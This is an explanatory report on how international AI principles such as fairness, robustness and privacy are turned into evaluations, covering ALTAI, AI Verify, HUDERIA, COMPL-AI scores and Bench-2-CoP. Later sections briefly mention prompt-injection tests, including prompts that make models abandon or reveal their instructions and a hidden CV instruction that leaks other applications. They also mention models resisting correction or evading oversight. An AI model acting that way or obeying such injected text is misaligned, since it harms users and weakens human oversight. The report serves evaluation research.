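| AI literacy | Recommendation to governments on skills | Not on the list | Principle, with awareness | Not on the list |
| Proportionality | Not on the list | Not on the list; mentioned under fairness | Principle, with doing no harm | Not on the list |
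| Labour rights | Part of the human rights principle | Not on the list | Not on the list; policy chapter on labour | Not on the list |

The gaps matter when a company uses one of these lists to decide what to evaluate. Under its proportionality principle, for example, UNESCO wants anyone who uses AI to justify the choice by showing that the method suits a legitimate aim and goes no further than the aim requires. An employer with twelve applicants for one job might struggle to explain why it needs a ranking tool. NIST raises a similar question when it suggests an early "go/no-go" decision, but this is in another part of its framework, so an evaluator who checks only the seven characteristics will miss it. That evaluator could also give a tool full marks without checking how much electricity it uses, although NIST mentions environmental damage among the harms AI can cause.

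*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares NIST's framework with the EU's AI Act and the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. The Act regulates particular systems and the companies responsible for them, NIST offers a way of managing risk, and the ISO standard concerns how an organisation runs itself. The paper criticises the tables that consultants and compliance teams use to match one to another. Even when a row is filled, these tables can mislead because they make the three look largely interchangeable.

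The texts also mean different things by "risk". The Act treats the ranking tool as high-risk because of its purpose, however well it performs in tests. An organisation that follows NIST would measure the risk in context and could conclude that it is low. A company that has matched its "risk management" procedures to all three texts may therefore have satisfied only one of them. Dhiman proposes a combined scheme that keeps these differences visible, but it is still a conceptual design without field trials.

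### What "fairness" covers

NIST's wording is the narrowest of the four because it ties fairness to managing harmful bias. But NIST also warns that reducing bias does not necessarily make a system fair. A system's predictions might be balanced across groups even though people with disabilities or poor internet access cannot use it.

The EU's expert group divided fairness into a substantive and a procedural side. The substantive side, as quoted in Ceweb.br's *Mapping principles of artificial intelligence*, includes freedom from unfair bias and an "equal and just distribution of both benefits and costs". The procedural side is the ability to contest a decision and obtain redress. UNESCO goes further, asking everyone involved in AI to promote social justice and make the benefits available to all, with attention to language, age, disability and culture. It also gives the most technologically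 advanced countries "a responsibility of solidarity" towards the least advanced.

The OECD does not define fairness. It lists fairness as a value alongside non-discrimination, equality, diversity, social justice and labour rights, which suggests that it differs from each of them.

The result of an audit can depend on which meaning is chosen. Suppose that 500 people in a city and 500 in the surrounding countryside are qualified for a job, and that the hypothetical ranking tool requires a video interview over a fast connection. Of these, 400 people apply from the city and only 100 from the countryside. The tool shortlists 20% of each group of applicants, which gives 80 people from the city and 20 from the countryside. The impact ratio is 1.0, so an auditor who compares only applicants will find no discrimination. As shares of everyone qualified, however, the shortlisting rates are 16% and 4%,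 and the ratio is 0.25.

UNESCO asks governments to promote equity between rural and urban areas in access to AI, so the second ratio matters for fairness in UNESCO's sense. Neither ratio settles whether the tool is fair in the EU group's procedural sense, because a rejected applicant also needs some way to challenge the result. The company can honestly report 1.0 and call the tool fair, but it has answered only the easiest of these questions, the one for which it already has the data.

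Who writes a document seems to affect what a word means in it. Jobin's team found that companies wrote much less about discrimination than about fairness or bias. Data protection authorities favoured audits as a way to secure fairness. An earlier keyword study, cited by Gornet and colleagues, found that Google and the British government often used "bias" and "fairness" but not "diversity", a word the European Commission used.

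The meanings of other common words vary just as much. Some calls for transparency meant that companies should publish source code, while others meant that they should disclose how they use data, what a system cannot do, who is responsible for it or how much money they have invested. Few documents defined responsibility. Some assigned it to developers and others to designers, institutions or the whole industry, and they disagreed about whether an AI system could itself be accountable.

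The principles can also conflict. Developers may want larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, but the right to privacy lets people keep their data out. UNESCO acknowledges such tensions and asks for a judgement in each context, guided by proportionality and human rights. This is sensible, but two evaluators can then follow the same text and reach opposite conclusions about the same dataset.

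### The American dispute over bias

In 2023, NIST distinguished three sources of harmful bias: systemic bias in institutions and society, statistical bias in data and calculations, and the cognitive biases of the people involved. All three can put some groups at a disadvantage. The Trump administration is instead worried about developers building their own political views into a model.

That worry is why the AI Action Plan instructs NIST to drop diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other subjects, from the framework. NIST was still revising the text in mid-2026, according to Dhiman. President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on the day the plan came out in July 2025. The order sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the large language models that federal agencies buy. Under the first, truth-seeking, models should answer factual questions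 accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, ideological neutrality, developers must not intentionally put partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The government argues that agencies should not spend public money on models that sacrifice accuracy to a social agenda, and that people need reliable answers from tools they increasingly use to learn about the world. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders. Google's Gemini model did produce similar images, and in February 2024 Google apologised and stopped it from generating images of people.

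Critics reply that the government is imposing its own viewpoint. The order calls DEI a dogma and gives the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as examples. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in August 2025 that the policy would push companies to align their models' answers with the administration's views. It also expected companies to abandon work on racial and gender bias, and their models to become less accurate as a result.

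The critics have the stronger argument about neutrality. An image of a medieval pope can be checked against history, so the truth-seeking principle would cover it without the neutrality principle. Whether systemic racism explains a gap in hiring is partly a factual question and partly a political one, and the order takes a side by classing the concept as ideology. But the policy is milder in practice than its title suggests, because it applies to what agencies buy and lets suppliers comply by disclosing the instructions, specifications or evaluations behind a model. Much of the checking concerns process, since guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 told agencies to ask suppliers for a way to report bad outputs and for documents such as acceptable use policies and model cards, which describe how a model was built and tested.

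For evaluators, the dispute means that "unbiased" can now mean either politically neutral or fair to different groups of people. A language model could give balanced answers about abortion or taxation and still rank women below equally qualified men, or it could rank everyone evenly and lecture its users about politics. A test for one quality gives almost no information about the other. The two can also conflict. If the maker of a ranking tool adjusts it to narrow a gap between black and white applicants, a reader of the 2023 framework may see a harmful bias being managed, while a reader of the order may see ideological manipulation.

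### The shared words in Chinese texts

A Chinese government expert committee published eight governance principles in June 2019, a month after the OECD's. The Chinese principles include fairness and justice, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, and shared responsibility. Under the principles, developers should eliminate bias and discrimination from data and algorithms as far as possible. A European reader would find little to object to in their provisions on the treatment of individuals.

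The texts use "safety" to mean different things. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and officials use it for political stability as well as for protection from accidents and attacks. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and to avoid content that incites people to overthrow the state. They also require measures against discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age and other characteristics. A national technical standard on the security of these services lists violations of socialist values first among the risks, ahead of discrimination. A model that gave a frank account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings could therefore fail a safety assessment in China, although the same answer would count in its favour elsewhere.

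Chinese diplomats also use "fairness" to describe relations between states. The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 asserts that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system, and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development. In that sense, American limits on chip exports are unfair. UNESCO's idea of solidarity between countries is related to this sense of fairness, but NIST's idea of managing bias is not.

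The United States and China both now attach political conditions to what AI models may produce. The American order only limits what federal agencies buy, while the Chinese rules bind every provider that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Each government can describe its condition with a word from the international lists of principles. The US plan also calls for officials to test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party positions.

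Translation also makes the texts harder to compare. Gornet and her co-authors excluded unofficial translations because a translator can import assumptions. Their example is a term usually translated into English as "harmony", a word with moral associations that the original authors may not have intended. A count of shared words in translated documents therefore partly reflects the translators' word choices.

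### Mittelstadt's objection and the reply

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, published the same year as the OECD and EU group's lists, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that such agreement was worth less than it seemed. He calls fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts". People can understand these concepts and still disagree about what they require, because their political and moral beliefs differ. Signing a shared list postpones that disagreement until someone has to build or judge a particular system.

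He compares AI with medicine, whose ethics rest on four similar principles: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. In his view, these principles work tolerably well in medicine because doctors have four things that AI developers lack.

Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. A company that sells hiring software owes its main duty to its shareholders, and the applicants rejected using that software are not its customers. Medicine also has a long professional history, in which scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study led to more specific rules. Ethics committees and professional boards apply medicine's principles to particular cases. Negligent doctors can lose their licence to practise, whereas software engineers usually don't need a licence to work.

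Mittelstadt accepts that hospitals and drug companies also face commercial pressure, but argues that strict regulation protects their patients, while the rules for AI are patchy. He also cites evidence that written codes alone change little. One study found that the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A review of many studies found that codes had a discernible effect only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

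His most important point for evaluation is that agreement on a principle does not extend to the requirements people derive from it, so each step from principle to requirement needs its own justification. A company that cites the OECD to support its pass mark is therefore claiming authority that the OECD never gave.

Defenders of common principles can accept much of this and still value the agreement. If governments had first needed to agree on what fairness means, they would probably never have signed anything. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend what lawyers call an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people act together on a practical matter without agreeing on the reasons. They cite the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example. Its supporters held incompatible religious and political philosophies, and the declaration was not binding. But it gave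 later negotiators a starting point, and in 1966 the UN adopted two covenants that turned most of its rights into treaty obligations.

The analogy supports AI principles only up to a point. As *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) explains, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed the idea for people who agree on particular cases but disagree about principles. With the AI lists, governments agree on the principles but disagree about the cases. Stix and Maas write that an agreement on a certification scheme with named safety tests tells people what to do, while an agreement that developers should be "responsible" may not. They call vague agreement without concrete policy the worst of both worlds because it discourages debate about the principles and produces no action.

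The reply is therefore convincing only where somebody gives the words a specific meaning. The EU has done so by turning parts of its expert group's list into legal duties backed by fines, and the Council of Europe by writing similar principles into a treaty. Mittelstadt had allowed for this in 2019, when he wrote that a principled approach could count as a success if it led to a unified framework with clear fiduciary duties towards users and the people whose data AI systems process. The EU's AI Act meets only part of that test, since it does not oblige the maker of a ranking tool to put the applicant's interests before its own.

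Turning these words into specific requirements is also slow. Makers of hiring tools won't have to meet the corresponding duties until more than eight years after the EU group's guidelines were published.

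## How a principle becomes a test, a score and a pass mark

Governments agreed on words such as "safe" and "fair" without settling how to check them, so the people who build an evaluation have to decide. They choose a requirement, a metric, a test procedure, a way to turn the results into a score, and a pass mark. Each choice narrows the principle. Some narrowing is unavoidable, because nobody can test a word like "fair" directly, but a reader who sees only whether a system passed cannot tell how much of the principle the evaluation covered.

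### From "robust" to a verdict

Suppose the maker of the hypothetical ranking tool wants to show that it is robust, a word that both the OECD and the EU's expert group use. Its engineers decide that the layout of a CV should not affect the applicant's ranking. That is sensible, but they could equally have required the tool to withstand applicants who try to game it, or to keep working when the job market changes.

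The metric is the share of applicants who move on or off the shortlist when the engineers reformat their CVs. With a shortlist of 200, an applicant who slips from 200th place to 201st counts the same as one who falls from first place to last.

The engineers then run the test on 1,000 CVs that one customer has on file, all in English, and reformat them one at a time. The status changes for 18 of the 900 text documents and 25 of the 100 scanned ones, so the score is 43 in 1,000, or 4.3%. A product manager has set the pass mark at 5%, so the tool passes and the website describes it as robust. Yet a change of layout altered the result for a quarter of the people who sent in a scan. If the manager had applied the 5% mark to each type of file separately, the tool would have failed.

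In this example, governments chose only the word. The engineers chose the requirement and the metric, the CVs came from one customer's archive, and the manager chose the pass mark and the level at which to apply it. When the manager set the pass mark also matters, because the tool could fail a 5% mark set before the test, but not one set after the engineers had reported 4.3%.

The verdict leaves out most of what the engineers know. An accurate version would be that reformatting changed the result for 4.3% of 1,000 English CVs from one employer and for a much larger share of the scanned CVs, but companies rarely advertise this much detail.

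### ALTAI: a list of questions

The EU expert group's self-assessment checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), goes no further than requirements. The group tested a draft with more than 350 participants in 2019 before publishing the final version. The list has questions under each of the group's seven requirements. Under fairness, for instance, an organisation says whether it has a strategy for avoiding unfair bias in its data and algorithm. Under privacy, it says whether the system uses personal data and whether it has taken steps such as a data protection impact assessment. A web version turned the answers into a diagram of how well the organisation believed it met each requirement, and added recommendations.

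ALTAI contains no metric or test procedure. An honest team can still learn a lot from it. For example, a company that has never decided who handles complaints from rejected applicants will notice when it reaches the question. But the quality of the answers depends on what the team knows.

### AI Verify: documents, with tests for three principles

Singapore's government launched AI Verify in May 2022 and released the code publicly in June 2023. It combines process checks with software that tests the model. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* sets out 11 principles, each with its own checks. One transparency check is whether the company has an internal policy on what it tells consumers about its AI, and the policy document serves as evidence. The current version has 106 checks, from 17 on safety and 15 on transparency down to one on explainability.

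Only three of the 11 principles have a technical test. In version 2.0 of the software, these are fairness, explainability and robustness, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*. To test robustness, the software alters the data, for example by blurring images, and measures the model's accuracy before and after. The framework relies on documents for the other eight principles, including safety, security and accountability. A company could therefore truthfully report that it had assessed its tool against 11 internationally recognised principles, even though software had tested the tool against only three.

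The software also accepts only models that work on tables of data or on images. It could test a ranking tool that scores applicants from a table of qualifications and years of experience, but not one built on a large language model. An update on 29 May 2025 extended the process checks to generative AI, but tests for language models are in a separate toolkit, Project Moonshot.

In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) added detailed guidance on such tests, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*. It covers five risks: hallucination (the invention of facts), biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and vulnerability to prompts designed to override an application's safeguards. It advises companies to test the whole application first, as a user would encounter it, and then to examine components such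 as filters if the results are poor. Testing the whole application matches what a recruiter buys better than testing the model alone. IMDA drew on a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested real applications.

IMDA recommends public benchmarks for some of these risks but none for biased decisions or data leaks. It explains that fairness depends on how an application is used, and that a leak depends on which records the application can reach. Singapore is also trying to turn this work into an international standard. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposal, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for common methods of benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI.

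### HUDERIA: a judgement about people's rights

The Council of Europe's committee on AI adopted HUDERIA in November 2024 as a companion to the treaty. HUDERIA, as its name abbreviates, is a risk and impact assessment for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is guidance, and countries that join the treaty may use a different method.

Assessors first establish what the system is for, who built it and how, where people will use it and which rights it could affect. They consult people the system may affect. They then judge each possible harm by how serious it would be, how many people it would reach, whether anyone could undo it and how likely it is. Finally, they plan how to prevent or reduce the harms and give people a remedy. They repeat the assessment when the system or its surroundings change.

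Assessors might decide that one wrongful rejection by the ranking tool does limited damage because the applicant can apply elsewhere. But if forty employers in the same region use the tool, it may reject the same person forty times. This harm depends on how many customers the company has, so it would not show up in any benchmark score for the model. HUDERIA also lets assessors conclude that an employer should not use the tool at all, which can hardly be inferred from a robustness test score.

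The weakness is that two competent teams can rate the same harm differently, and a third team has no calculation to repeat. The ratings depend heavily on whom each team consults. A company that talks only to its customers will hear about slow software but little about unfair rejections.

| Design | Thing assessed | What the assessors do | What they produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI (2020) | A system and the organisation behind it | Answer questions about their own work | Self-ratings and recommendations |
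| AI Verify (2022, updated 2025) | A system and the organisation's procedures | Collect documents; run software tests for three principles | A report |
| HUDERIA (2024) | A system in its setting | Study the context, consult people, judge harms | A plan to reduce harms |
| COMPL-AI (2024) | A language model | Run benchmarks | Scores from 0 to 1 |

None of the four designs includes a pass mark. COMPL-AI comes closest to giving a result that could be marked pass or fail, and the published detail is enough to follow every step.

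### COMPL-AI: from the AI Act to 18 requirements

*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to turn the EU's AI Act into numbers. The team came from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the Swiss company LatticeFlow AI. They wanted a tool that developers of large language models could use to assess themselves, and they stressed that it was not official software for checking compliance.

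They searched the whole Act for duties that could concern a language model, either as a general-purpose model or as part of a high-risk system. They rewrote each duty as a property that AI researchers already study, then sorted the properties under the principles in Recital 27. The recital mentions accountability as a seventh principle but does not define it, so they left it out before testing began and worked with the other six, although nearly every international list of principles includes it.

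The result was 18 technical requirements, 12 of which have benchmarks, according to *VERA* (2026), a paper on a dashboard for reading benchmark results.

| Principle | Requirements that the team derived | How they check them |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None | No check |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness and predictability; resistance to cyberattack; corrigibility | Benchmarks, except for corrigibility |
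| Privacy and data governance | Suitable training data; no copyright infringement; user privacy | Benchmarks, though one needs the training data |
| Transparency | Capabilities and limitations; interpretability; disclosure of AI; traceability; explainability; summary of risks; summary of evaluations; general description | Benchmarks for the first four; no test for explainability; summaries and a form for the rest |
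| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Absence of bias; absence of discrimination | Benchmarks |
| Social and environmental well-being | Environmental impact; harmful content | A form and a calculation; benchmarks |

The benchmarks came from earlier research. To measure robustness, for example, the team took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rewrote them with spelling mistakes, in other dialects or in different words, and checked whether models still answered correctly. To measure resistance to cyberattack, they used handwritten prompts designed to make a model abandon or reveal its instructions. To measure harmful content, they gave models the beginnings of toxic or ambiguous texts and ran the continuations through a toxicity detector.

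The row for human agency and oversight is empty because the team read that principle as a duty on the people who build and run the whole system, not as a technical requirement on the model inside it. This is reasonable for staffing and training, since a model cannot give a recruiter time to check its rankings. But whether a system stops when a person tells it to depends partly on how the model behaves, and testers can at least try that out.

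The paper derived a requirement for corrigibility but could not test it, because researchers had neither an agreed definition nor a benchmark, and because corrigibility depends heavily on the rest of the product. The derivation is also doubtful, because the EU AI Act is concerned with correcting outcomes rather than systems. Article 7 lists what the European Commission should consider when it adds new uses to the high-risk list, including whether people can easily correct or reverse an outcome. In AI safety research, "corrigible" usually describes a system that lets people correct it or switch it off. An employer may be able to reverse the rejection of a job applicant even if the model resists correction. A model that accepts every correction may still cause harm that nobody can undo.

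Explainability could not be turned into a test because suitable tools were lacking. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to describe, where applicable, any features that help explain an output. A language model will readily give a reason for its answer, but Guldimann and colleagues judged such explanations too unreliable to measure.

### The results for 12 models

The team ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models, nine with published weights and three that companies offered only as a service. Each benchmark gave a score from 0 to 1, where higher was better. The team averaged the benchmark scores to get a score for each requirement, then averaged those to score each principle, and averaged the principle scores to get an overall score. For the three closed models, some figures came from the companies' own reports or official evaluations, and some tests could not be run.

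| Model | Robustness and safety | Transparency | Fairness and diversity | Privacy and data | Well-being | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3-8B | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
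| Llama 2-70B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Yi-34B | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Llama 2-13B | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Llama 2-7B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

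The overall scores are close together, but the models differed widely in robustness and safety, where the smaller and older ones did worst. Capability scores were a poor guide to the other scores. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.89 for capabilities but 0.50 for absence of discrimination, while Llama 2-70B scored 0.60 for capabilities and had the highest score for absence of discrimination, 0.63. Guldimann and colleagues attribute this to developers prioritising capability over everything else. That explanation fits the figures, although two benchmarks are weak evidence for ranking models on discrimination.

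Missing tests can distort a model's average score. All 12 models scored zero for traceability because none marked its text with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies it as machine-made. GPT-4 Turbo's transparency score is the average of 0.89, 0.98, 0.97 and 0, which is 0.71. The team could not run the interpretability tests on Claude 3 Opus, so its score is the average of only 0.91, 1.00 and 0, which is 0.64. Claude did better than GPT-4 Turbo on the other two requirements that both were tested on, but its transparency score was lower because the zero counted for a third of its average rather than a quarter.

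The ranking also depends on whether the team averaged by principle or by requirement. Averaging by principle puts Yi-34B ahead of Mixtral-8x7B by 0.75 to 0.74. Averaging all the requirements directly gives more weight to principles with many requirements, and it puts Mixtral ahead by 0.69 to 0.68. The team used simple averages because the Act does not rank its requirements. That is a fair reason not to invent weights, but any average still weights its parts, and nothing in the Act supports one method over the other. The team did say they did not want to rank models.

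Guldimann and colleagues concluded that none of the models fully complied with the Act. The main reason was that developers had published too little about how they trained the models and on what data, which had little to do with benchmarks. The duties for general-purpose models had not yet started in 2024, so the developers were not breaking them. The researchers acknowledged that they could not turn the scores into conclusions about compliance until someone set standards.

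### Privacy, from the Act's wording to a perfect score

Every model scored a full 1 for user privacy, which is remarkable given that their developers had trained them on huge quantities of internet text. They scored this high because the requirement became narrower at each step.

Recital 27 describes systems that people develop and use "in compliance with existing privacy and data protection rules". Article 2(7) adds that EU law on personal data, privacy and confidential communications continues to apply. The main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers much more than leaks. A company needs a legal ground for using someone's data, must tell people what it does with the data, and must often correct or delete the data on request. It should not collect more data than it needs or keep data longer than necessary.

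Because the team tested models in isolation, they reduced all this to whether a model had memorised personal details from its training data and would reveal them. They used a metric called association, in which the tester gives the model some context, such as a person's name, and checks whether it produces a matching private detail, such as an email address.

The procedure requires a list of people whose details were in the training data, but for most of the 12 models only the developers knew what that data contained. The team instead used part of the Pile, a public collection of text that several developers are known to have used. The team therefore asked many of the models about people whose details those models may never have been trained on.

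Such a test can easily miss a problem. Suppose a model's training data contains the names of 100 million people, and the model has memorised the private details of 10,000 of them. A tester who picks 1,000 of the names at random has about a 90% chance of picking none of the 10,000. The model would then get a perfect score, even though it would reveal those people's details to anyone who asked about them. A developer with access to the training data could search for the details most likely to have been memorised, such as those that appear many times.

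Guldimann and colleagues called the privacy and copyright benchmarks largely ineffective and attributed the perfect scores to the limits of current tests. But they still included the privacy score in the average. Together with a copyright test that had much the same fault, it gave every model 0.99 or 1.00 for privacy and data governance and raised every overall score. Without that principle, GPT-4 Turbo's overall score would have fallen from 0.84 to 0.80, and Mistral-7B's from 0.72 to 0.66.

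Even a perfect memorisation test would leave out most of what privacy means to a job applicant. It cannot show whether the maker of the ranking tool keeps rejected CVs for ten years, uses them to train its next product or deletes them when an applicant asks. It also cannot show whether the tool can guess from a CV that someone is pregnant or ill, though the COMPL-AI paper itself lists such inference among the risks of language models. An applicant might also hide an instruction in a CV that makes the tool display other people's applications. That leak would come from the employer's records, which is why IMDA has no general benchmark for data leakage.

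A later benchmark tested legal conduct more directly and got the opposite result. According to the French AI news site ActuIA, the LARA benchmark of May 2026 tested 12 models on more than 3,000 scenarios about the GDPR and the AI Act, and none fully met European requirements. Claude Opus 4.1 complied in about 54% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 10%. These are different models from the 12 in COMPL-AI, so the comparison can't show whether models have improved or got worse. But it suggests that a buyer can learn little from a perfect memorisation score about whether a model will handle personal data lawfully.

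### Later versions and newer models

The COMPL-AI team has since rebuilt its tests. ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI*, the project's code page, lists 27 tests under nine requirements in the second version. Nine of the tests measure capabilities, and harder tests have replaced some that the best models had nearly mastered. The list has no test for privacy, copyright or watermarks. Dropping the privacy test was more honest than keeping it, because every model passed, but two of the six principles now have no measurement, since human oversight never had one. The developers also warn that scores from the two versions are not comparable, even on a benchmark of the same name, because they changed how models answer. They plan to add coverage of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

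Few published COMPL-AI results cover recent models. LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI Identifies Critical Compliance Gaps in DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports on two small models that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by further training models from Meta and Alibaba. They ranked last on the leaderboard for cybersecurity, scored below average for bias and did well on toxicity. Developers who adapt a model can evidently undo some of the original's safety work, so a score for the original is no guide to the adapted version. By September 2025, the files for the public leaderboard, in LatticeFlow AI's *compl-ai-board*, had not changed for about nine months. Companies replace their models several times a year, so the leaderboard is a record of older models.

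Other researchers have graded newer models under the Act's name with different tests. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* gave letter grades to 17 models in early 2026 for respect for human rights, support for democracy, historical accuracy and avoidance of social harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got an A with 81 points and Claude Opus 4.6 a B with 79, because EuroSafeAI starts an A at 80. The Act contains no such figure and does not require a model to endorse democracy. DeepSeek V4 Flash's certificate has a D for resistance to historical revisionism next to a score of "undefined", which looks like a missing result that the software turned into a fail. EuroSafeAI describes its data as preliminary, but a buyer who sees only the letter would not know any of this.

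### Bench-2-CoP: what the popular benchmarks cover

While COMPL-AI starts from the law and looks for tests, *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) starts from benchmarks that developers already use and checks which of the EU's concerns they cover. It takes those concerns from the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which names 13 capabilities that could make a model dangerous, such as skill in cyberattacks, and nine "propensities", or behavioural tendencies, such as discriminatory bias.

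The researchers gathered 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks. Big developers commonly reported results on five of them, including MMLU, the bias test BBQ and TruthfulQA, which is designed to elicit popular falsehoods. The sixth was Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of very hard academic questions. There were too many questions to classify by hand, so the researchers used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify each one by the capabilities and propensities it tested, which could be more than one.

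On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate, 31.2% unreliable performance and 17.2% discriminatory bias. These averages give all six benchmarks equal weight, so TruthfulQA, with 790 questions, counts as much as MMLU, with 115,700. In a simple count of questions, hallucination still leads with 104,640, about 54% of the total, but bias rises from third to second with 29% and reliability falls to third with 19%.

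No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research on its own. These capabilities matter most to the worry that people could lose control of an AI system. No question tested whether a model would collude or clash with other AI systems, either. Autonomy had five questions, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats had 17.

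Large question counts are weak evidence of good coverage. Most of the questions on hallucination came from MMLU, where the AI judge treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, although a model can answer wrongly without inventing anything. More than 6,000 MMLU questions counted as tests of processing images or sound, although they were text that described something visual. And 96.4% of all questions on bias came from BBQ, so developers who report only these benchmarks depend on one test's definition of bias.

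Before trusting the AI judge, Prandi and colleagues had experts label 597 of the questions and compared their labels with the judge's. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. This is good agreement for common categories, but it is little evidence about rare ones, because a sample of 597 would probably contain no question about, say, evading oversight, and so could not show whether the judge would recognise one.

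At least one result suggests that the judge misclassified questions. It classed 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. Prandi and colleagues take this as a sign of the exam's foresight, but questions in advanced mathematics or ancient languages don't show what a model would do with its knowledge. The count of MMLU questions is also too high for a study of testing. It matches the full downloadable dataset, which includes nearly 100,000 practice questions for training models. The test itself has about 14,000.

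The choice of six benchmarks limits the conclusion further. Prandi and colleagues did not analyse SecureBio, a set of tests on biological risks, although they list it among those that OpenAI and Anthropic reported. Their figure of 17 questions on such weapons therefore understates what these two companies had tested. They also left out the private evaluations that developers commission from specialist organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which do study autonomy and deception. They argue that the public cannot use tests it cannot see to hold a company to account. The study gives strong evidence that a developer cannot meet the Code's demands by pointing to its scores on these six benchmarks, but it does not establish that nobody tests for loss of control.

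### Who sets the pass mark

Most organisations that build the tests decline to set a pass mark. The *AI Verify Primer* (AI Verify Foundation, 2023) states that AI Verify "does not define ethical standards" and has "no pass or fail". IMDA does want companies to have pass marks but leaves each organisation to choose its own, because a tool for medical diagnosis needs to be more accurate than one that answers customers' enquiries. This is sound advice, but it means that two makers of hiring tools can both report that they met their safety thresholds even if one threshold was much lower. The claim is therefore useless to a buyer unless the company publishes its threshold and the reason for it.

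Article 9 of the AI Act similarly requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The word "prior" means a manager cannot pick the pass mark after seeing the result. But the Act does not give the numbers, and providers of hiring tools can carry out the required assessment without an outside body.

Harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, are supposed to fill part of this gap. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the duties it covers. A company may use another method, but then it has to show that the method is good enough. Most companies will want the presumption, so the people who write the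 standards will have great influence over what the Act requires.

In 2023 the Commission asked two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on subjects that include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They missed the original deadline of April 2025. The first draft to reach public consultation, on 30 October 2025, was prEN 18286, which covers quality management. That month CEN and CENELEC also adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, such as letting a draft skip its final vote if it did well in consultation. They aimed to have the main standards ready in the last quarter of 2026. Even on that schedule, companies would have only about a year to apply them before the duties for hiring tools start in December 2027.

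The standards are unlikely to supply a single pass mark for fairness or accuracy. A quality management standard describes how a company should organise its work, and a standard on accuracy has to cover systems that mark exams as well as ones that sort job applications. It can set out how a provider should choose a metric, record the reasons and report the uncertainty, but the provider will probably still choose the pass mark. Standards committees also consist largely of technical experts, many of whom work for companies the standards will affect, and it is far from obvious that they should decide how many wrongful rejections a society ought to tolerate.

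### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, object to the final judgement in this process, arguing that the EU conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The Act is meant to promote trustworthy AI, but it requires that a high-risk system's remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable". A system whose risks experts have accepted then counts as one that people can trust.

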